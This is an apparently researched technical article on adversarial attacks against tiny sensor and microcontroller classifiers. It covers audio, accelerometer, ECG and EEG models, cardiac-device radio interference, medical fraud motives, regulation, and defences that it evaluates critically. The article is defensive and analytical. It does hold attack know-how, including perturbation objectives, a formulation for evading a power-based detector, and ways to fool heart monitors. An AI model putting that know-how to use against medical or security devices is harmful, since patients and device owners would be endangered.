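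In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, presented in 2026, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues tested a perturbation that more closely resembles the effect of a room. They made each frequency band louder or quieter by a constant factor for the whole clip, so the attacker had only 64 or 128 numbers to choose. On a public set of spoken commands, factors computed with a version of PGD caused significantly more errors than factors from a random search. The test was digital and used large networks, and an attacker would struggle to apply such a filter to another person's voice. But the result suggests that an unlucky combination of room and microphone could cause some errors without an attacker.

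Coarse sounds can remain effective after playback if the model has learned to respond to them. *STEP* (2026) reports a test of backdoor triggers, which are sounds that an attacker has trained a model to respond to. After playback in a meeting room, the triggers worked on a speech-command recogniser in 90 to 100% of recordings. An attacker using adversarial examples does not alter the training and has to rely on weaknesses the model already has.

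### Electromagnetic pulses at a fence

An attacker can also change sensor readings without moving anything or making a sound. In *TinyML meets IoBT against Sensor Hacking*, a February 2024 security workshop paper, Singh and Mishra aimed electromagnetic pulses at two devices meant to guard a border fence. One was a conventional alarm, with an accelerometer wired to a microcontroller that checked the readings against a fixed threshold. The other was a board with a built-in accelerometer and an int8 network that classified the fence's movements as wind or intrusion, using only 1.7 KB of working memory.

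The pulses made the conventional device's readings useless. In one attempt, the reading on one axis went from 0.19 to −84.58, and on the vertical axis from 9.81, which is normal gravity in m/s², to −77.22. Singh and Mishra describe the change as up to 446 times the original value, a ratio that high only because the original value was close to zero. On the vertical axis, the change was at most about 11 times the original.

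Of the 18 false readings that Singh and Mishra list, 14 lie within 0.1 of either −84.5 or −77.2, across different axes and attempts. A sensor measuring an actual disturbance would be unlikely to keep returning the same two values. The pulses may instead have corrupted the data on the wires between the sensor and the chip.

The classifications on the other board did not change during the attack, and Singh and Mishra attribute this to its machine learning. Their experiment can't show this, because the two devices also differed in their boards, sensors and wiring. They also list no raw readings for the board with the network, so the pulses may never have altered its input. Running the network on the wired device would have been a fairer test. The network might have done somewhat better than a threshold there, since it classifies a stretch of readings at once. A single false reading of −84 among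 100 ordinary ones would set off a simple threshold immediately, but it would change their average by less than 1.

### Disturbance and computed perturbation

Both the pulses and the altered gestures of Shah and colleagues change what an accelerometer appears to measure, but only the altered gestures depend on the model. An attacker disturbs a sensor by putting energy into it or its wires, with little control over the resulting readings. When computing a perturbation, the attacker uses the model, or a copy of it, to work out which way each reading should move.

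The linear argument about small changes gives a rough estimate of how much more effective a computed perturbation is than random noise. If a gesture consists of 128 readings on each of three axes, or 384 numbers, a computed perturbation shifts the model's score about √384, or 20, times as far as random noise of the same strength. A disturbance that isn't computed can make up for this by being much stronger, as the pulses were when they changed readings by more than 80 m/s². It requires no knowledge of the model, but such readings are easy to recognise as impossible for a fence.

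Only a computed perturbation lets the attacker choose which wrong answer the model gives. An intruder at the fence wants the device to report wind, but huge false readings would set off the conventional alarm. They might help the intruder only if the guards grew tired of false alarms and switched the system off. Similarly, loud noise can stop a lock from recognizing its owner's command but can't be relied on to make it detect "open". A disturbance can produce a particular wrong answer if the model always reacts to it in the same way, but the attacker can't choose which answer.

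Computing a perturbation doesn't guarantee this control once the signal passes through a real sensor. Protopopov had full knowledge of the model, but the best recording produced the chosen phrase in four plays out of ten. Li and colleagues also computed their music, but only to stop Alexa from responding. They didn't try to wake the device when nobody had called it.

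## Attacks on heart monitors and the stakes in health care

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the small voltages that a beating heart produces on the skin. Watches and chest patches record a single-lead ECG, which is one series of readings over time, like the data from one axis of an accelerometer. Software sorts the recording into classes such as normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Researchers have fooled such software by editing recordings on a computer, but a group that added its perturbations to a live recording had much less success.

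### Smoothing a jagged perturbation

Han, Hu and colleagues described the best-known attack in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), and it appeared in *Nature Medicine* as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020). They used 8,528 single-lead recordings from a 2017 contest, each between 9 seconds and about a minute long. The recordings included 5,076 with a normal rhythm, 758 with atrial fibrillation, 2,415 with another rhythm and 279 with only noise. A 13-layer convolutional network, trained on 90% of the recordings, classified 88% of the rest correctly.

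PGD fooled this network but left visible traces, because it pushes many values to the upper or lower limit. This looks like faint grain in a photograph, but it makes an ECG line jump between two levels in square waves that a heart doesn't produce.

Han and colleagues therefore replaced each value of the perturbation with a weighted average of its neighbours. Suppose the perturbation drops from +10 to −10 between two readings. An equal average over five readings turns this into 10, 6, 2, −2, −6, −10, which is a slope instead of a cliff. Their version combines five averages, which span 5 to 19 readings and give the nearest readings the most weight:

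x′ = x + (1/5) · Σ (θ ∗ Kᵢ)

Here θ is the unsmoothed perturbation, Kᵢ is one set of weights, and ∗ means taking the weighted average at every reading. Smoothing a finished perturbation could remove the detail that fooled the network, so they ran PGD on θ and calculated the loss after smoothing.

The attack caused the network to misclassify 74% of the test recordings it had previously classified correctly. It was designed to make the network label atrial fibrillation as "normal" and give any wrong label for the other classes.

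Two clinicians then compared 250 altered recordings with the originals and judged, on average, that 246.5 pairs belonged to the same class. They also tried to pick the altered recording in each pair, and were right 95% of the time for plain PGD and 62% for the smoothed version, compared with 50% for guessing. Han and colleagues call the smoothed recordings indistinguishable from real ones, which is slightly too strong, since the better of the two clinicians was right 65% of the time. *ECGadv* (2019) reports a similar test with 12 recordings, in which cardiologists gave every altered version the same label as its original.

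Han and colleagues' attack was digital and white-box. According to Medical Xpress's *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), they acknowledged it would be hard to repeat on a real device, because the attacker would need direct access to the data. Han and colleagues don't give the network's size, but its designers built it for a contest, and it is almost certainly larger than a typical microcontroller network.

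### Classifiers small enough to wear

Heart-rhythm classifiers can be very small. *ECG-LDC* (Tran, Tran and Do, 2026) reports 97.18% accuracy with 3.86 kB of memory, though on a programmable chip rather than a microcontroller. *Real-Time Cardiac Arrhythmia Classification Using TinyML on Ultra-Low-Cost Microcontrollers* describes a convolutional network on an 8-bit Arduino UNO that detected 97.6% of abnormal beats in a benchmark. *ArrythML* (2026) uses about 95,000 ECG segments to test quantized networks on a microcontroller. There seems to be no published adversarial attack on such a classifier running on its chip. Recent attacks have been tested on larger models or on general-purpose computers.

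One of them concerns identity rather than disease. Rai and Kafley (2025), in *Lightweight MobileNetV1+GRU for ECG Biometric Authentication*, trained a network to recognise people by their heartbeats, using four public datasets. They attacked it with FGSM, with these results:

| Limit ε | ECG-ID | MIT-BIH | CYBHi | PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.31% | 99.34% | 91.74% | 99.22% |
| 0.0001 | 89.19% | 96.82% | 29.83% | 70.04% |
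| 0.001 | 57.49% | 88.13% | 20.63% | 63.33% |
| 0.1 | 0.80% | 0.87% | 17.57% | 9.77% |

Rai and Kafley call the models for three of the datasets "highly robust", which is hard to reconcile with accuracies below 10% in the last row. The first two attacks would probably fail on an int-8 device anyway, because a change of 0.001 is at most about a quarter of an 8-bit step and rounding would remove it. The strongest attack would survive rounding, but it apparently changes the network's input, a picture computed from the heartbeat, and not the heartbeat itself. There may be no voltage at the skin that would produce the altered picture.

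The model is also less lightweight than the paper's title suggests. Rai and Kafley do not report its size, and they only simulate a wearable. The dimensions they list imply that the recurrent layer alone has about 540,000 parameters. At 8 bits each, those would take up more than half the flash on a microcontroller with 1 MB.

Researchers have also recently attacked classifiers of brain signals recorded from the scalp by electroencephalogram (EEG). In *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, Chowdhury and Hossain (2026) report that their small convolutional network stayed more accurate under gradient-based attacks than three established EEG networks. They see this as a sign that lightweight designs could be more reliable. However, gradient masking can produce the same result, as it did in the tests on int-8 image classifiers.

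Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*, built a test bench for seizure detectors that includes FGSM and PGD. The attacker can push the detector towards reporting a seizure, away from it, or towards the opposite of its current answer. The detector runs on a graphics processor. They describe PGD as the stronger attack, but they limit it to 10 steps of 0.01 each. It can therefore move a reading by at most 0.1 from where it starts, although they test limits of up to 1.0. FGSM has no such cap. At limits above 0.1, their PGD results could make a detector look more robust than it is.

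No one seems to have run any of these attacks on a wearable device. The closest test remains Shah and colleagues' attack on a gesture classifier running on an ESP32.

### From a file to the skin

In a physical attack, the perturbation has to appear as a voltage between the electrodes, on top of a heart signal of about one millivolt. Digital attacks often limit the change to 10 microvolts, which is 1% of that signal. A physical attacker also has no finished recording to work from, because the attack takes place while the heart signal is being recorded.

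The monitor's filter removes much of what a digital attack would add to the signal. Monitors typically take 300 to 360 readings a second, and one common filter setting keeps only frequencies between 0.5 and 50 Hz. At 300 readings a second, a perturbation that changes direction at every reading is a 150 Hz wave, far above the filter's limit. To pass, a perturbation must take at least six readings to complete each cycle. Smoothed perturbations, which are harder for a cardiologist to see, are therefore also more likely to pass through the filter.

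Movement disturbs a heart monitor's signal mainly between 1 and 10 Hz, inside the range that the filter has to keep, and the disturbance can be strong enough to resemble a heartbeat. An attacker's much fainter pattern has to fool the model despite this interference.

Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, designed short patterns with these limits in mind. Their target was a network that sorts single heartbeats into five classes. For a pattern p and a target class y*, they solved

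maximise over p: E[ log P(y* | b + shift(p)) ] − λ · (the part of p that the filter would remove)

The average E is over many heartbeats b and random time shifts, as in expectation over transformation, so that one pattern works on any beat without exact timing. They also limited the pattern's height, because the monitor splits the recording into single beats before classifying them and might count a taller pattern as an extra beat.

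They then recorded a healthy volunteer's heartbeat through chest electrodes and added a pattern 40 times in two minutes. They repeated this ten times for each pattern.

| Chosen wrong class | Height of the pattern, as a share of the beat | Success in files | Extra wrong beats per 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature beat from the upper heart | 19% | 65.4% | about 5 |
| Premature beat from the lower heart | 40% | 56.2% | about 3 |

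Success fell from more than half of attempts to roughly one in ten. The first result is also less clear than it seems, because the network reported about 12 such beats per session without any attack. The second pattern did more damage than the table shows. It worked much better as an untargeted attack, making the network put about 45 beats per session in a wrong class other than its target.

Ono and colleagues added the pattern by wire after the monitor's amplifier, so it passed through the filter but not an electrode. They also had full knowledge of the network, and they write that a specialist looking at the trace would become suspicious. Their experiment lies between direct injection and a physical attack, and an attack that began at the skin would probably succeed less often.

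### Interference with cardiac devices

Radio interference can reach a cardiac sensor because the leads that connect its electrodes can act as antennas. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) tested this on an external ECG machine, a pacemaker and three implantable defibrillators. They connected the ECG machine to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes if untreated. Under interference, the machine reported a pulse of 66 beats per minute, but two of its leads were unplugged from the simulator and lay within 5 cm of the transmitter.

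The implants stop pacing when they detect a signal that they register as a natural heartbeat. The researchers tried to trigger this response, and the distances are the greatest at which they succeeded.

| Setting | Greatest distance |
|---|---|
| Leads in open air | 0.68 to 1.57 m |
| Whole device and leads in salt water | No effect |
| Only the tips of the leads in salt water | 3 to 5 cm |
| Artificial human body | 8 cm |

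One of the three defibrillators also delivered a needless shock at up to 1.67 m, but only in air. The paper's abstract gives a range of under 5 cm for devices immersed in salt water, though the detailed results show an effect only when the device itself stayed dry. The body therefore protected these implants well against the transmitter that Foo Kune and colleagues used. They expect a more powerful transmitter to reach farther, and they ran only two trials in the artificial body. The implants with known dates were from 2005 to 2007, so the distances may not apply to current models.

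These attacks didn't involve machine learning. Foo Kune and colleagues drowned out the real signal with a forged one. Unlike the pulses at the border fence, the forged signal could produce a wrong answer that the attacker chose, such as a steady heartbeat, without any knowledge of a model. An attacker who can do this has little need for an adversarial example, just like one who can feed data into the wires.

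### Fraud and harm

Finlayson and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2019 that the motive for attacking medical software comes from the way health care is paid for. The review *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* summarises their reasoning about the United States, where official guidelines can oblige an insurer to pay for a procedure once a patient's results meet certain criteria. This gives people a reason to alter a borderline result so that it qualifies, and the manipulation is hard to prove because experts often disagree about borderline cases. *Rebirth of Distributed AI*, another review, adds that insurers are likely to rely on machine-learning models for decisions about claims worth billions of dollars.

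A digital attack is realistic in insurance fraud because a dishonest clinic can edit a heart recording before submitting it, and the perturbation doesn't have to pass through an electrode or a filter. But the model that checks the claim would run on an insurer's server, so this risk has little to do with microcontrollers.

Ono and colleagues consider fraud committed by tampering with the heart monitor. A patient might hide an irregular rhythm to avoid paying for treatment, hospital staff might fake one to bill for unnecessary procedures, and a manufacturer could build the tampering into the device. Insurers and pharmacies could also profit but would need an accomplice with access to the device. Ono and colleagues think hospital staff, who would otherwise be the ones to notice a strange trace, are the most likely attackers because they handle the device and might know how the classifier works.

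All of these attackers have options as simple as covering the stop sign with a bag. The patient could put the monitor on a healthy friend, and the clinic could submit another patient's recording.

Someone who wants to injure a patient usually can't edit the recording and has to reach the device or its signal instead. Han and colleagues mention pacemakers and defibrillators as possible targets, and Huckelberry and colleagues stress the danger of a wrong diagnosis in their 2024 survey. Neither Han and colleagues nor Ono and colleagues report that anyone has harmed a patient with an adversarial example.

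### A missed alarm and a false one

A false alarm prompts someone to check the recording or the patient. If a watch wrongly reports atrial fibrillation, a doctor should read the trace and record a new ECG before prescribing anything. In Han and colleagues' study, clinicians put 98.6% of the altered recordings in the same class as the originals, so reading the trace would catch nearly all false alarms caused by their method. A carer can check a reported seizure by looking at the patient. False alarms still cause worry and needless tests, and frequent ones can lead people to stop responding. A false alarm in an implanted defibrillator is more dangerous because the device delivers a shock before anyone can check.

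*SCAR* (2025) describes perturbations meant to fool the cardiologist as well as the classifier. It calls the cardiologist a "Human Firewall" who easily spots fine jitter, and proposes instead distorting a healthy trace until it resembles real disease. If the cardiologist also sees disease in the trace, the classifier has made the same mistake a person would, and the trace is closer to a forged document than to an adversarial example. A new recording on another machine would expose the distortion, but rereading the trace wouldn't.

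If the classifier misses an abnormal rhythm, no alarm prompts anyone to check the recording. A doctor could find the problem by reviewing the whole recording, but the classifier is meant to spare doctors that work. Otherwise, the problem has to be found through symptoms, a routine examination or a second sensor. A routine ECG can miss atrial fibrillation that comes and goes. In a hospital, a pulse sensor on the finger would contradict an ECG machine that reported a steady heartbeat during ventricular fibrillation.

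Mohammadi and Zarei's results with ordinary noise suggest that crude interference can cause this quieter failure. With noise as strong as the EEG signal, their detector found 36% of seizures instead of 57%, but false alarms also fell from 16.7 to 1.5 a day, so a carer might think the device was working better.

When the detector missed a seizure, it usually did so consistently, so asking a doctor to check only the uncertain cases would not have helped much. Mohammadi and Zarei ran the detector five times on each recording with random parts of the network switched off, to see whether its answer changed. During missed seizures, only 3 to 5% of the runs, on average, reported a seizure.

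### What regulators require

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since 2023 to medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Before selling such a device, the manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, show that it has processes to keep the device secure, and list the software components. The law doesn't mention manipulated sensor inputs. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on devices with AI mentions them under the name "model evasion", but such guidance is not binding.

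The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to protect software against unauthorised access. The EU's AI Act names adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk systems must withstand where appropriate. Many medical devices with AI will count as high-risk, but the Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to them yet.

Both sets of rules largely let the manufacturer decide which attacks to test. A company could run FGSM on recordings in a computer and never examine what reaches the chip through the electrodes. Radio interference falls under separate standards for electromagnetic compatibility. Foo Kune and colleagues point out that a cardiac device cannot filter out interference in the frequency range of the heartbeat without weakening the heartbeat signal too, a difficulty that such standards can't remove.

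## Defences that fit on a microcontroller

A small device has little room for defensive software. The keyword-spotting network described earlier left only about 100 KB of working memory for everything else on its board. The easiest defences to fit are therefore those a developer applies on an ordinary computer before loading the model onto the chip.

### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss J small on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has made the worst change allowed by the limit ε:

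minimise over θ: E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the untargeted attack from the first section, and developers usually approximate it with PGD:

1. Take a batch of training images and hold the weights still while PGD computes a perturbation for each image.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.
3. Repeat with the next batch. Old perturbations go stale because the weights have changed.

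Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes about eleven gradient calculations per weight update instead of one. The developer's computer does all the extra work. The finished network has the same layers and number of weights as a normally trained one, so it needs no extra memory or time on the chip.

Costa and Pinto tested PGD training and three related methods on their three models. Sinkhorn adversarial training also uses PGD, but with a loss that pulls the network's internal representations of altered images towards those of the originals. Ensemble adversarial training uses images altered to fool other classifiers. Defensive distillation trains one network on the smoothed class probabilities of another. For each method, Costa and Pinto retrained the float-32 parent and then converted it. The table gives the accuracy of the int-8 versions without an attack.

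| Training | CIFAR-10 | Visual Wake Words | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.50% | 91.00% | 97.00% |
| PGD | 81.76% | 78.47% | 96.01% |
| Sinkhorn | 81.27% | 77.86% | 95.06% |
| Ensemble | 85.62% | 74.76% | 97.43% |
| Distillation | 82.58% | 82.94% | 95.00% |

On these figures, PGD training more than doubles the person detector's errors on ordinary images, which is a serious drawback for a doorbell that may never be attacked. The true increase may be smaller. Under one version of Square Attack, the retrained detector classified 88.00% of images correctly, compared with 78.47% with no attack. Square Attack can't correct a model's mistakes, so the attacked images must have been easier than those in the accuracy test. If the 91.00% also comes from an easier sample, the training did not cause all of the drop to 78.47%.

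### What PGD training bought

The next table shows the adversarial accuracy of the int-8 networks before and after PGD training. Costa and Pinto ran every attack again on the retrained networks, or on their float-32 versions for the transferred attacks, so this is a fair test of the defence against an attacker who knows about it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, before | After | Visual Wake Words, before | After |
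|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, transferred | 9.80% | 73.20% | 2.20% | 81.40% |
| C&W-L∞, transferred | 5.60% | 18.00% | 3.30% | 42.60% |
| DeepFool, transferred | 78.40% | 43.40% | 69.90% | 43.60% |
| Square-L∞, direct | 82.30% | 79.00% | 86.00% | 88.00% |
| GeoDA, direct | 13.00% | 13.00% | – | – |

The gain against AutoAttack is large, but on CIFAR-10 that attack could change each value by only about one pixel step. C&W-L∞ has no such limit, and the L2 norm of its perturbation on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.26 to 0.66. If spread evenly, that is roughly three pixel steps per value, well below the customary eight. GeoDA also succeeded as often as before, with a perturbation about two and a half times as large. PGD training therefore makes the attacker use a larger perturbation, but it does not stop an attacker who is able to do so.

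DeepFool did more damage after the training than before it. The retrained network's decision boundary is farther from the inputs, so DeepFool has to make a larger change to cross it, and rounding is less likely to remove a larger change. The int-8 version therefore lost some of the accidental protection that rounding had given it.

Costa and Pinto conclude that none of the four methods prevents transfer. They attribute this to quantization shift and misaligned slopes, which none of the methods addresses, but misalignment explained little of their earlier results. A simpler explanation is that the int-8 network is a close copy of the retrained parent, so a perturbation big enough to fool the parent usually fools the copy too.

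Testing distillation against only one attack can give misleading results. The distilled int-8 CIFAR-10 network kept 65.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, but C&W-L∞ cut it to 5.00% with a perturbation no larger than it needed against the undefended network. Gradient masking probably explains the difference. Ensemble training did not help even against AutoAttack, which reduced accuracy to 8.20%.

### Cleaning the input

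Costa and Pinto also tested two defences that process the image before classification. Feature Squeezing makes a second copy of the image with fewer brightness levels and smoother detail, classifies both copies, and rejects the input if the two sets of scores differ too much. The second copy of a Visual Wake Words image takes up 27 KB, which most boards can spare. The main drawback is speed, because the network has to run at least twice. A board that classifies four images a second would drop to two.

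Pixel Defend is far too demanding for a microcontroller. It uses another neural network, PixelCNN, which has learned what ordinary training images look like, to replace improbable pixel values with more probable ones. It processes the image one value at a time, so even if each value took no longer than one run of the classifier, a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 values would take that same board nearly 13 minutes. PixelCNN also grows with the size of the image, and Costa and Pinto tried it only on CIFAR-10 because their hardware couldn't handle more.

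In tests, cleaning the input worked very well against small perturbations but failed as they grew. A calculation for Feature Squeezing suggests why. Reducing 256 brightness levels to 16 puts the remaining levels 17 steps apart. If an attacker brightens every pixel by one step, about one pixel in 17 jumps by 17 steps and the rest stay the same, so the average change is still one step. Squeezing therefore mostly adds disorder to the perturbation, which is enough to undo one that barely crossed the decision boundary, as DeepFool's do, but not one that went well past it. Smoothing removes fine patterns but leaves coarse ones.

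Costa and Pinto also tested only adversarial examples computed for the undefended networks, because cleaning can cause gradient masking. An attacker who knows about the squeezing could compute the perturbation through it with the straight-through estimator, much as researchers did with a printer and camera. Cleaning would probably protect less against that attacker than these tests suggest.

### Weights with three possible values

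Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks*, designed a network whose small size is meant to defend it against attacks. It has about a million parameters, and most of its weights can take only three values. Limiting the weights in this way shrinks the network from 4.5 MB to 410 KB, small enough for their target microcontroller, the STM32H7.

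The network was trained with QKeras, a library that rounds the weights during training so that the network learns to cope with the rounding error. In each iteration, the method randomly selects some weights to round, favouring those that rounding changes least, and leaves the rest at full precision. The proportion of rounded weights grows until all are rounded.

Ayaz and colleagues argue that this training has the effect of Jacobian regularization, a known defence that adds a penalty to the loss:

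J(θ, x, y) + λ · Σ (slope of each output with respect to each input value)²

With smaller slopes, a small change to the input moves the output less. Their proof relies on QKeras computing these slopes layer by layer during training. But backpropagation computes them for every network, and computing a slope doesn't reduce it. By this argument, their full-precision network should be robust too, but they say it isn't. The noise that rounding adds during training is a more plausible source of any robustness.

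Their measured results look excellent. The table compares the ternary network with undefended networks from the MLPerf Tiny benchmark.

| Data | Network | No attack | PGD | Square | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Benchmark | 85.0% | 64.1% | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ternary | 80.6% | 80.8% | 73.6% | 83.8% |
| Spoken commands | Benchmark | 89.1% | 15.4% | 15.1% | 14.7% |
| Spoken commands | Ternary | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 95.4% |

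The attacks behind the CIFAR-10 figures were weak. PGD could change each greyscale image by a total of only 0.6 across all pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that is about 0.15 of an 8-bit brightness step per pixel. Square Attack could change each pixel by up to 0.6, which is enough to ruin a picture, yet the undefended benchmark network kept 65.5% accuracy. Costa and Pinto reduced a float-32 network to 6.10% with a fortieth of that limit, so something was evidently wrong with the Square Attack search. Ayaz and colleagues also used only 100 CIFAR-10 images for these tests.

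A larger test used 10,000 images and limits of 8, 16 and 32 pixel steps for PGD, but allowed only seven iterations of two steps each. PGD could therefore change a pixel by at most 14 steps, so the limits of 16 and 32 had no effect.

None of these attacks took the defence into account. Ayaz and colleagues don't report the obvious check, which is to compute perturbations on an unrounded copy of the network and transfer them to the ternary one. The check matters because Bernhard and colleagues had found severe gradient masking in similar networks. Until someone runs it, the ternary network is best regarded as a good way to save memory rather than as a proven defence.

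### Listening to the chip's power supply

A chip draws slightly different amounts of current depending on the numbers it processes. Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, use this to detect adversarial inputs without any access to the model, which suits a company that has licensed a network it cannot inspect. AdvScan works as follows:

1. Before deployment, record the power use while the network processes about 100 ordinary inputs of each class. Filter the recordings, keep one per class as a template, and measure how closely the others correlate with it.
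2. When a new input arrives, record the power use during the network's last layer and note which class the network chooses.
3. Correlate the new recording with the template for that class.
4. Use a t-test to calculate how probable such a correlation would be for an ordinary input. Raise an alarm if the probability is below 1 in 100,000.

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two microcontrollers, an STM32F303RC with a Cortex-M4 core and an STM32L562RE with a Cortex-M33. The networks classified CIFAR-10 images, handwritten digits and spoken commands, and the attacks were FGSM, PGD and three versions of C&W. Out of 318,400 inputs, AdvScan missed 40 adversarial ones and raised no false alarms.

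The paper does not report how many of the inputs were ordinary, so the false-alarm rate is hard to judge. At the chosen threshold, even 318,400 ordinary inputs should produce only about three false alarms. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 2.6 million frames a day, which would mean about 26 false alarms a day.

AdvScan needs only a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line and an analogue-to-digital converter to measure the voltage across it. A recording takes up 10 KB, and ten full-length templates would need another 100 KB of storage. With the chip's own converter, the check finishes in 2.6 milliseconds, and the device can hold back its answer until then. With an external converter and a second microcontroller, the check takes between 13 and 871 milliseconds, depending on the connection.

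It is unclear, however, how the cheaper version records its signal. The filter selects a signal at 26.25 MHz, but the built-in converters take only about 5 million samples a second, and a converter can directly record only frequencies below half its sampling rate. A faster signal can appear in the samples as a slower one, but Paul and Zuzak don't explain whether they relied on that. The external converter takes 105 million samples a second, which is fast enough to record the signal directly.

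It's also unclear what AdvScan detects. To explain the effect, Paul and Zuzak altered images of the digit 0 until the network read them as 6, and showed that the last layer's activations were far from those of ordinary zeros. But an ordinary 6 would also produce activations far from those of a 0. Useful controls would have been inputs with random noise of the same strength and ordinary images that the network gets wrong.

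They did try an attacker who knows the detector. This attacker weakened the perturbation until the alarm stopped, and in 500 attempts per attack the network's answer was always correct by then. A more capable attacker would include the detector in the search, for example with

minimise over δ: J(θ, x + δ, t) + λ · ‖h(x + δ) − μₜ‖²

where h gives the activations of the last layer and μₜ is their average for ordinary inputs of the target class t. If the power use follows the activations, as Paul and Zuzak argue, imitating ordinary activations should also produce ordinary power use. They didn't test such an attack, so AdvScan's detection rate applies to attackers who aren't trying to avoid it.

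### Patches and forged sensor data

Most of the defences so far assume a small digital perturbation. Training a network to withstand changes of a few steps per pixel does not prepare it for a sticker that changes some pixels by 200. The developer can extend adversarial training to patches by pasting an optimised patch into the training images at random places and sizes, which again adds no work for the chip. Such training does not help against the photograph of an empty porch that an attacker could send down the doorbell's wires, because the photograph contains no perturbation. The chip's power use is also normal, so it would not reveal the attack. These cases need checks on the sensor data themselves.

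The least demanding check is agreement across frames. The firmware stores the last few labels, which takes a few bytes, and acts only on the majority label. If frames are independent, an attack that works in 20% of them would succeed against a five-frame vote only 6% of the time. But an attack that works in 84.8% of frames, as the abstract stickers did in the drive-by test, would succeed 97% of the time, so voting increases the success rate of an attack that is already effective. Successive frames also look alike, which makes voting less useful than this calculation suggests.

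The firmware could instead switch on the lamp if any of the last 30 frames shows a person. A hiding pattern must then work in every frame, as with the cars that remember signs. However, this rule is prone to false alarms. A detector that wrongly reports a person in 10% of empty frames would trigger it 96% of the time.

A second sensor of a different kind helps because one printed pattern rarely fools both. A doorbell could add a passive infrared sensor, which responds to a warm body moving past, whatever is printed on the person's shirt. A distance sensor on the nano-drone would detect a patch half a metre away even if the network reported a person at two metres. Such sensors are cheap and need little memory, but they use power and a few pins, and the developer has to decide what happens when their readings conflict. If either sensor can switch on the lamp, an intruder has to evade both,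 but a passing dog may trigger it. Requiring both to detect a person prevents that false alarm, but an intruder then needs to fool only one.

A sensor can authenticate its readings to protect against data forged on the wires. For each frame, the sensor uses a secret key it shares with the microcontroller to compute a short code from the pixel values and a running counter. The microcontroller repeats the calculation and rejects the frame if the codes differ. The counter stops an attacker from replaying an old frame. Assuming the software needs 30 processor cycles per byte, checking a 27 KB frame takes about 7 milliseconds at 120 MHz, or a fifth of the processor's time at 30 frames a second. A chip with built-in encryption hardware would need less processor time. The camera must also be able to compute the code, which simple camera modules generally can't do.

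Authentication would also make it harder to copy a model by injecting images directly, though an attacker could still show the camera 50,000 pictures on a screen. The manufacturer also has to lock the debugging port, or the attacker can read the key from memory along with the weights. The authentication code proves only that a frame came from the camera, so it doesn't stop an attacker from placing an adversarial patch in the camera's view.
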